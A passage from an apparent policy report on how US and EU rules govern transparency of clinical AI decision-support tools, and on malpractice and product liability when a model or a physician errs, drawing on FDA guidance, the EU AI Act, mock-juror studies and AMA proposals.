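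In its 2022 guidance, the FDA excluded time-critical software under the third criterion. The new guidance, issued on 6 January 2026, moves this limit to the fourth criterion, which Covington says leaves the overall approach the same. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January with a minor correction. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), it deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third criterion.

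### What changed on single recommendations

The 2022 guidance was stricter about software that gave one answer. *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, from the law firm King & Spalding, explains that software failed the third criterion if it recommended a single option or gave a patient's risk of having a disease. The firm objected that the Act asks only for software to support or provide recommendations. National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance Clinical Decision Support Technology Implications Software* adds that even saying a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease counted as a specific diagnostic output.

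Software that gives a specific diagnosis or directive still fails the third criterion in the 2026 guidance. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. Its examples include recommending a particular antibiotic and naming one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The law has not changed, so the agency could withdraw this policy. The policy would not cover software that told the 68-year-old's physician only "pneumonia", since heart failure is also a plausible diagnosis.

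The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment often followed a wrong ranked list, so the older preference for several options was not clearly safer.

### What FDA review requires of an opaque image model

Software that fails the criteria is a device, but it is still legal. A developer can sell an opaque image model after FDA review without showing that physicians can review the basis for its outputs. The Act therefore requires the most openness from software that works with written information, and exempts nothing that reads images, where deep networks are most common. This is logical because the FDA leaves the checking to physicians when they can check the advice themselves, and otherwise examines the evidence that the product is safe and effective. This second route resembles Holm's Validation View.

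What a developer must disclose in that review depends on the type of device. The federal regulation for software that helps clinicians detect and characterise disease on medical images is a useful example. Developers have to give the FDA a detailed description of the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs, main components and limitations. They also have to show that clinicians read images better with the software than without it, which is stronger evidence than the software's accuracy alone. The labelling must then tell users:

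- which patients and imaging equipment the software is for;
- what its inputs and outputs are;
- when it may fail or perform worse than expected, such as on poor images or in certain groups;
- how the developer tested it, on what data, and how results varied with factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

All of this concerns the model in general, and the regulation does not require an explanation of why the software flagged a particular image. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published voluntary joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The principles encourage developers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. That qualifier means a developer can follow the principles even when nobody can state the logic of a deep network.

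### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Devices based on language models raise a further problem, because nobody can test every question a user might type. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how to regulate devices that use AI to produce text or other content (FDA, 2026). According to the FDA's page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy.

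Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the ideas in the FDA's paper in detail. The FDA would rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, and riskier functions would need more evidence. Developers would first test the finished product on up to ten kinds of competence, much as medical trainees are examined, and then confirm the results in more realistic settings. Some products would need a study with real patients, but others might need only a test on past cases.

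Two of the ten competences, safety and communication, concern whether a physician could notice a mistake. A device would fail on safety if it sounded confident about contested or outdated information, and the communication tests would cover automation bias. Both would test how the product behaves, without requiring an explanation of how it reached an answer.

The paper also suggests a confidential file in which the company behind a language model could tell the FDA about the model's training data, its failures in health care and its results in different groups. Device makers could refer to the file if the company agreed. This could improve the FDA's review, but it would not show physicians the information.

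The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, strongly favours this trade. Monitoring can catch failures that no earlier test would find, such as those that follow an update to the underlying model, but patients would bear more of the risk in the meantime. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* suggests that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

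Comments closed on 19 October. They came from patients, health care providers and device companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments and describes their advice as conflicting.

### The health-record rule on source attributes

A separate US rule, HTI-1, applies whether or not the FDA considers a tool to be a device. It covers health-record software certified under a voluntary programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). According to the National Law Review, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products. A developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of a certified product must give users a set of facts about the tool, called *source attributes*.

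The rule defines a predictive tool as any technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to predict, classify, recommend, evaluate or analyse. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the attributes should help users decide for themselves whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

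The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, lists many of the details that users must be able to see, including the tool's developer, funding source, output, intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to make these details available in plain language, on the screen or through a link. The rule's full list also has entries for the tool's performance on outside data and on the hospital's own data, but a developer may mark these as unavailable.

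These facts would help a physician learn that a model was not meant for patients like the 68-year-old. They would be less useful for finding a bad input, because the rule singles out demographic data, social circumstances and health assessments. It would not necessarily have revealed that Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders. The rule also doesn't require reasons for an individual patient's score.

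ONC has proposed to end the requirement. Its proposed rule, HTI-5, would eliminate 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* says one of the revisions would "fully remove" the requirements, which it calls an AI "model card". ONC argues that the criteria it wants to cut are already well established in products, duplicate other rules or impede innovation, and that cutting them would reduce costs. The first reason is weak for the model card, since developers had been subject to the requirement for only about a year. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows the change taking effect as soon as a final rule does. In late August 2026, ONC's website still described HTI-5 as a proposal.

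### The European Union's rules

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, a category that covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Two of the Act's articles affect what clinicians see.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance in particular groups and the specifications for the input data. They must describe technical features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so a developer could argue that this requirement doesn't apply to a network without such features.

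Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The article does not explicitly require that they be shown reasons for each output, so a developer might try to comply by showing calibrated probabilities and clear warnings instead.

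Article 86 gives the right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision, not to the clinician. A patient could ask the hospital to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The hospital could probably answer by describing how the physician weighed the network's score against the examination, without explaining the network. The right also covers only certain listed uses, which include emergency triage but not software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. If a network reads a patient's X-ray, the patient would usually have no claim under this article.

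The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers a second, narrower route. It lets people demand meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions made about them entirely by computer. This provision usually won't apply if a physician makes the final decision. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient might argue that a model's score is also an automated decision if the physician routinely accepts it, although that would extend the ruling from lending to medicine.

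In 2025 the court ruled that the person must get an explanation they can understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula does not satisfy this duty to inform. By that standard, disclosing every weight of a deep network would not be enough.

The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a year later than previously planned, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The amendments that delay the rules were in force by 29 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They also move the deadline for listed uses such as emergency triage from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament says the delay allows time to prepare the necessary standards and support.

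Medical device makers will probably have to follow both the EU AI Act and the existing device rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, written before the final text, notes that the deal exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act but did not exempt medical devices.

### The American Medical Association's policy

At its annual meeting in June 2026, the AMA adopted a policy that decision support should give physicians information they can "understand, evaluate, and trust". The policy committed the AMA to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for evidence attribution, evaluation, validation, transparency and explainability. Evidence attribution would help physicians check a language model's citations, and physicians had asked for validation in the AMA's own survey. But the standards have not yet been written, so developers do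 not know whether a saliency map would count as an explanation. The AMA cannot compel developers to act, but it can lobby those who can, and it has separately called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI.

The AMA was more specific about insurers. It wants them to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind any coverage denial that involved AI. Its chief executive, John Whyte, was talking about health plans, not diagnostic software, when he said that AI "should never function as an unaccountable black box". The demand is also easier for insurers to meet, because they can be asked to identify the coverage criterion that a patient did not satisfy, while a network that reads X-rays may have no such criterion.

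### Facts about the model or reasons for an output

| Requirement | Facts about the model | Reasons behind one output | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures Act, fourth criterion | Intended use, inputs, method, data, validation | Partly: the patient's unknowns and, ideally, how the logic applied | In force, but only for software that seeks the exemption |
| FDA rule for software that detects disease on images | Patients, equipment, test results, known limits | No | In force |
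| US source attributes | Purpose, out-of-scope uses, training and test data | No | ONC has proposed removal |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Purpose, accuracy, risks, performance in groups | Only where the system has features that help explain its output | Medical devices from August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Role of the AI in the decision | Main elements of the decision, for the patient | Listed uses only, such as emergency triage |
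| AMA policy | Validation and transparency | Explainability, not yet defined | Not binding |

A US physician who used an authorised device to read the 68-year-old's X-ray could expect to learn whom the developer tested it on, how accurate it was and when it tends to fail. None of the US rules would entitle the physician to an explanation of why the network gave pneumonia 0.60. Explanations have done little so far to help physicians catch errors, so their absence may harm patients less than the lack of results from the hospital's own patients, which could show that 0.60 is too high. Of the requirements in the table, only the source-attribute rule has an entry for such local results, and developers may leave it blank.

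## Who is liable when the model or the physician is wrong

Suppose the 68-year-old's physician disregards the network's 0.60 for pneumonia and treats the patient for heart failure, but the patient has pneumonia and dies. If the family sues in the United States, the claim would usually be for *negligence*. They would have to prove that the physician owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the death.

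A physician breaches the duty by falling below the *standard of care*, which is roughly what a competent physician in the same specialty would have done in the same circumstances. Expert witnesses testify about the standard, and in a jury trial, the jurors decide whether the physician met it. A wrong diagnosis alone does not prove negligence. Blackman and Veerapen similarly judge physicians by whether they decided reasonably.

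Courts have rarely had to decide how AI changes this standard, and there are few established precedents (Bettelheim, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, 2026). Richard Anderson, who heads the country's largest physician-owned malpractice insurer, has seen almost no lawsuits involving AI (KevinMD, *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law*, 2026). The small number of lawsuits does not show that physicians are safe from liability, because most malpractice cases settle out of public view and the others can take years (Penn State, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*).

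### Standard and unusual advice

In a 2019 *JAMA* article, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen analyzed how existing law would probably apply to eight situations. In an invented example, the standard dose of a drug is 40 mg, and a model recommends either that or an unusual 80 mg. The recommendation may be right or wrong for this patient, and the physician either follows it or gives the other dose.

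| Model recommends | Advice is | Physician gives | Patient | Physician liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mg (standard) | Right | 40 mg | Recovers | No |
| 40 mg | Right | 80 mg | Harmed | Probably |
| 40 mg | Wrong | 40 mg | Harmed | Probably not |
| 40 mg | Wrong | 80 mg | Recovers | No |
| 80 mg (unusual) | Right | 80 mg | Recovers | No |
| 80 mg | Right | 40 mg | Harmed | Probably not |
| 80 mg | Wrong | 80 mg | Harmed | Probably |
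| 80 mg | Wrong | 40 mg | Recovers | No |

The physician risks liability only after giving 80 mg to a patient who is then harmed, whatever the model advised. The safest way to use AI is therefore to confirm what the physician would have done anyway, as Radiology Business' *How radiologists can avoid malpractice lawsuits when using AI* reports. Using AI this way removes much of the benefit of a model that can identify patients who need unusual treatment.

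Price and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *How to avoid malpractice suits stemming from AI utilization*, predict that physicians will be able to defend an unusual treatment by pointing to the AI's advice long before courts hold them liable for rejecting it. One reason is that courts generally protect a physician who follows an approach accepted by a respectable minority of the profession, even if that approach is becoming outdated. FDA authorisation or a specialty society's guideline could help make a model's advice part of the standard of care.

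### Why physicians are exposed either way

The table suits treatments better than diagnoses, because a guideline can set a dose but can't state whether a particular scan shows a bleed. The standard of care requires a radiologist to read the scan with ordinary skill and care, and a radiologist who does so will still miss some bleeds. If a model flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed, the patient's lawyer can use the flag as evidence that a careful reader would have seen it.

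A physician who follows an unusual recommendation from a black box has to defend it in court without knowing the reasons behind it, and "the model advised it" is not a medical reason. A physician who rejects a correct warning cannot show that it looked unreliable at the time, so jurors learn mainly that the model was right and the physician ignored it.

A saliency map might not help the physician's defence. If the physician treats the 68-year-old for heart failure and the patient dies of pneumonia, the family could use the map's red patch over the infected lung as persuasive evidence against the physician, though such maps often look just as sensible when the network is wrong. The physician's own notes would be a better defence if they recorded the examination findings, the BNP result, and how often the model's pneumonia alerts are right at that hospital.

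Price and colleagues also advised physicians to ask their malpractice insurers whether coverage differs for opaque algorithms that give little or no reasoning.

### What mock jurors decided

In 2021, Kevin Tobia and colleagues tested how ordinary people judge such cases. They gave a representative sample of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios, all of which ended in harm. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. HealthExec reports that giving standard care and following the AI each led participants to judge physicians less harshly. Physicians who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care did not get the leniency shown for following the AI.

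Participants were therefore more forgiving than the law in one situation, when a physician followed unusual advice that turned out to be wrong. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the jury pool is "surprisingly favorable" to the use of AI. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, one of the researchers, Alexander Stremitzer, cautions that real verdicts also depend on expert testimony and on how jurors influence one another.

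Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested missed diagnoses in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether AI was involved, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned its error rate. These are results for the brain bleed:

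| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and its negative results are wrong at a stated rate | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

A correct AI flag made participants much more likely to blame the radiologist. The drop from 56.3% to 50% when the AI also missed the bleed is small enough to be due to chance. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, which was again more than when the AI had missed it.

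Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rates. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they know it makes mistakes. Bettelheim notes that false alarms are almost inevitable. For a radiologist who dismissed a flag, the most relevant error rate is the share of flags that are false. In the earlier example of a hospital where 5% of patients had the disease, 95 of the model's 140 flags were false. A juror who knew this might think it reasonable to dismiss some of them. But a radiologist can only cite this figure if somebody has measured it, preferably at the same hospital.

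### Reading the scan twice

A second study by Bernstein's group, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the order of work matters. In its case, a 50-year-old arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating physician needed to rule out a brain bleed before giving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient received the drug and then suffered irreversible brain damage.

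The 282 participants read one of two versions. The radiologist either read the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag, or read it first without the AI and again after seeing the flag. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read it twice. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a plausible range of 11 to 33. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* notes that the lower figure is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient when the radiologist had no AI.

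The second reading protected the radiologist but did not help the patient, because both radiologists missed the bleed. Bernstein and colleagues did not test whether two readings would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

Both of Bernstein's studies used short written cases and participants who did not deliberate with other jurors. But they do reproduce an unfair feature of real trials, which is that jurors never hear about the flags a radiologist was right to dismiss, because unharmed patients have nothing to sue over.

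This gives physicians a reason to order more tests. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that disagreeing with AI is too risky for radiologists, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests. At the hospital where 95 of 140 flags were false, a radiologist who ordered a further scan for every flag would scan 95 healthy people to confirm 45 cases. That could still be worthwhile if the disease is dangerous and the scan is harmless.

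### What hospitals and developers answer for

Johns Hopkins researchers whom Bettelheim cites found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Current law has a similar result. Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that physicians and hospitals carry the burden. Her team held focus groups with 18 surgeons from the US and the EU, who generally accepted final responsibility even when they used AI.

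Hospitals are liable for the negligence of their employees, and sometimes for that of independent physicians whom patients reasonably take to be hospital staff. A patient could also argue that the hospital was careless in choosing a model or failing to check it. Courts have not settled how much checking they would require. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court could not decide whether a hospital had to investigate the devices its surgeons used. The court worried that a single hospital would duplicate the FDA's work with far less data. This objection is weaker for AI because a model's accuracy can differ between hospitals, and only local data can show by how much.

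A patient can sue a developer for negligence or under *product liability*, which makes a manufacturer responsible for a defective product even if the manufacturer took all possible care. The defect may lie in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. If a developer trained a model mainly on white patients and did not mention this, a black patient harmed by the model might claim that both the design and the warnings were defective. But US courts have been reluctant to treat health care software as a product, mainly because it only makes recommendations and a physician decides.

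FDA review can also protect a developer. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that premarket approval, the agency's strictest review, blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety. Most AI devices reach the market through a less strict review, which checks that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. This review gives developers much less protection.

### A heart-screening program in Alabama

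The Alabama Supreme Court issued one of the few relevant rulings, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, in May 2023. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for a heart check in August 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic used a screening program licensed from HeartWise. Clinic staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's headquarters in Texas, where employees entered them into its software. The software classified each result as normal or abnormal, and no physician at HeartWise reviewed the report.

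The report listed the ultrasound measurements of Sampson's heart as normal. A physician at the clinic testified that he did not believe anyone had interpreted the images themselves before Sampson died. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He collapsed and died in October, and a private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

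His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two physicians. A lower court ruled for all of them without a trial, and the Supreme Court upheld only part of that decision:

- **Negligence claim against HeartWise:** rejected, for several reasons.
- **Fraud claim against HeartWise:** revived, because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on what the company said about its program.
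- **Negligence claims against the clinic and physicians:** revived, because nobody had properly presented them to the lower court for a decision.
- **Fraud claim against the clinic:** rejected.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer, HeartWise, escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. HeartWise did argue that clinic staff had full discretion over treatment, but it also faced a fraud claim, which the article omits. Its brochure had advertised that the assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". A developer whose contract leaves the diagnosis to physicians may still be liable for advertising that promises patients more.

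It is unclear how far the case applies to deep learning, because HeartWise's software used screening protocols that a physician had developed. An expert could in principle have read those protocols and found the one that classified Sampson's result as normal.

### Proving a defect in a network nobody can read

With a deep network, a patient's lawyer has no written rule to criticise. A single wrong output is weak evidence of a defect, because even a well-calibrated model is wrong about some patients. The lawyer would need evidence from many patients, such as Tuttle and colleagues' finding that Epic's second sepsis model missed most cases in people under 34. Alternatively, an expert could erase a suspicious marker from the X-ray and rerun the network to see whether the output changes. Both require data or access that the hospital or developer controls, and the developer may have since replaced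 that version of the model.

The patient must also prove causation. If the physician would have made the same decision without the model, a defect in the model did not cause the harm. Jabbour and colleagues measured the effect of biased predictions across 457 clinicians, but a court has to decide what one clinician would have done.

Price and Cohen, in an abstract reproduced in Health Law Blog's *Medical Error & AI* (2023), add that a model's performance varies from place to place. If a network works well where the developer tested it but badly at another hospital, the developer can blame the hospital for not checking it, and the hospital can blame the developer for not warning it. Price and Cohen would make hospitals broadly liable, provided they can get the information they need to monitor the model. If a developer keeps that information secret, liability would shift to the developer, so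 the duty would fall on whoever is able to find the fault.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has addressed the problem of proof directly. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A patient still has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but a court can help in several ways:

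1. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. It must limit this to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
2. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
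3. If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical or scientific complexity, the patient needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The developer can rebut each presumption. The directive's preamble mentions machine learning as a complex technology, and gives the example of a patient who, without such a presumption, would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Suppose a network cleared a scan that showed cancer, and the disclosed test results show it misses twice as many cancers on that type of scanner as on others. The patient could argue that a defect is likely without explaining how the network classified the scan.

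The EU's new product liability rules apply to manufacturers, not to physicians who misjudge an output. Claims against physicians and hospitals still depend on each country's law, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based claims involving AI. Models on the market before the new rules' cut-off date remain under the old rules.

### The American Medical Association's proposals

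The AMA wants to move liability away from physicians. On 29 October 2026 it published a framework that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues doctors do not control much of how AI is developed and used, so they should not have to be the only safeguard against harm to patients. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can require a customer to cover a vendor's legal losses.

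In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required physicians to use a particular product. As an example, the AMA describes a physician who receives a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis and may be unable to verify the inputs.

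That example is a strong case for protection. Other cases would depend largely on the words "as intended". Some software is exempt from device regulation because physicians can review the basis for its advice. Its developer could argue that a physician who followed wrong advice without reviewing that basis had not used the product as intended. Broader protection would avoid this argument, but it would also cover physicians who had good reason to doubt an output and did not check it.

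Hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should monitor performance, because flaws in a black box are hard for anyone else to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. AdvaMed is objecting to regulation rather than directly to the AMA's liability shield, but the two are connected because less monitoring by developers would leave patients and physicians with less evidence when something goes wrong.

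Hospitals' view of the AMA's plan would probably depend on how well the tools work. Suppose a hospital and its physicians each pay for 50 of 100 injuries a year, and a new rule makes the hospital pay for all of them. If AI reduces the injuries to 40, the hospital pays for 10 fewer than before. If AI reduces them only to 70, patients still benefit, but the hospital pays for 20 more than before, so it might not buy the tool.

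A more radical proposal would treat the AI company as the health care provider. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, under which states would license companies to diagnose and treat patients through AI, in some cases without human supervision. The company would have a provider–patient relationship with anyone who relied on its service, which would make it easier to identify who owed the duty of care. A company could get a provisional licence automatically if the state did not decide within 90 days. Legislators introduced earlier versions of the bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. The AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician in its article *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

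### Whether patients must be told

Patients cannot question the part AI played in their care if they do not know about it. Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, describes a patient whose doctor reports that an MRI scan shows no tumour. The patient later discovers that an algorithm reached that conclusion. Rodriguez writes that current US law would not have required anyone to mention it. Some states are exceptions. Texas, for example, requires health care practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis.

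Many US courts require physicians to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important, a test from *Canterbury v. Spence*. Rodriguez argues that AI's role in a judgment meets this test. Courts already treat the involvement of a different surgeon, a trainee or someone outside the hospital who reads a scan as relevant to consent. Rodriguez therefore proposes that physicians tell patients whenever AI contributes meaningfully to a diagnosis or treatment decision. Physicians would not have to explain how the algorithm works, and patients would have no right to veto its use or demand care without it.

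Physicians could follow this rule even with a black box, which makes it more practical than a duty to explain how the network reached its output. Deciding when participation becomes meaningful is harder. A program clearly qualifies if it clears a scan before a radiologist sees it, but it might not if it only moves urgent scans to the top of the list, even though that affects how long other patients wait.

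*Canterbury* also concerns consent before treatment, but patients may want to know about AI when they receive a result. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (2025) cites studies in which patients wanted to know when clinicians used AI and to consent to it, but notes that health systems have no template for reporting this. Participants in its experiment saw both the AI's and the radiologist's interpretations of a lung scan. The researchers expect people at high risk of cancer to find it particularly hard to accept a radiologist's reassurance when the AI's interpretation is more concerning.

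The 68-year-old's physician could face the same difficulty. Telling the patient only that a computer favoured pneumonia might alarm them without helping them decide. The physician could add that the model's probabilities tend to be too high at this hospital and that the BNP result points to heart failure, which would give the patient reasons to accept the diagnosis or ask for another test.
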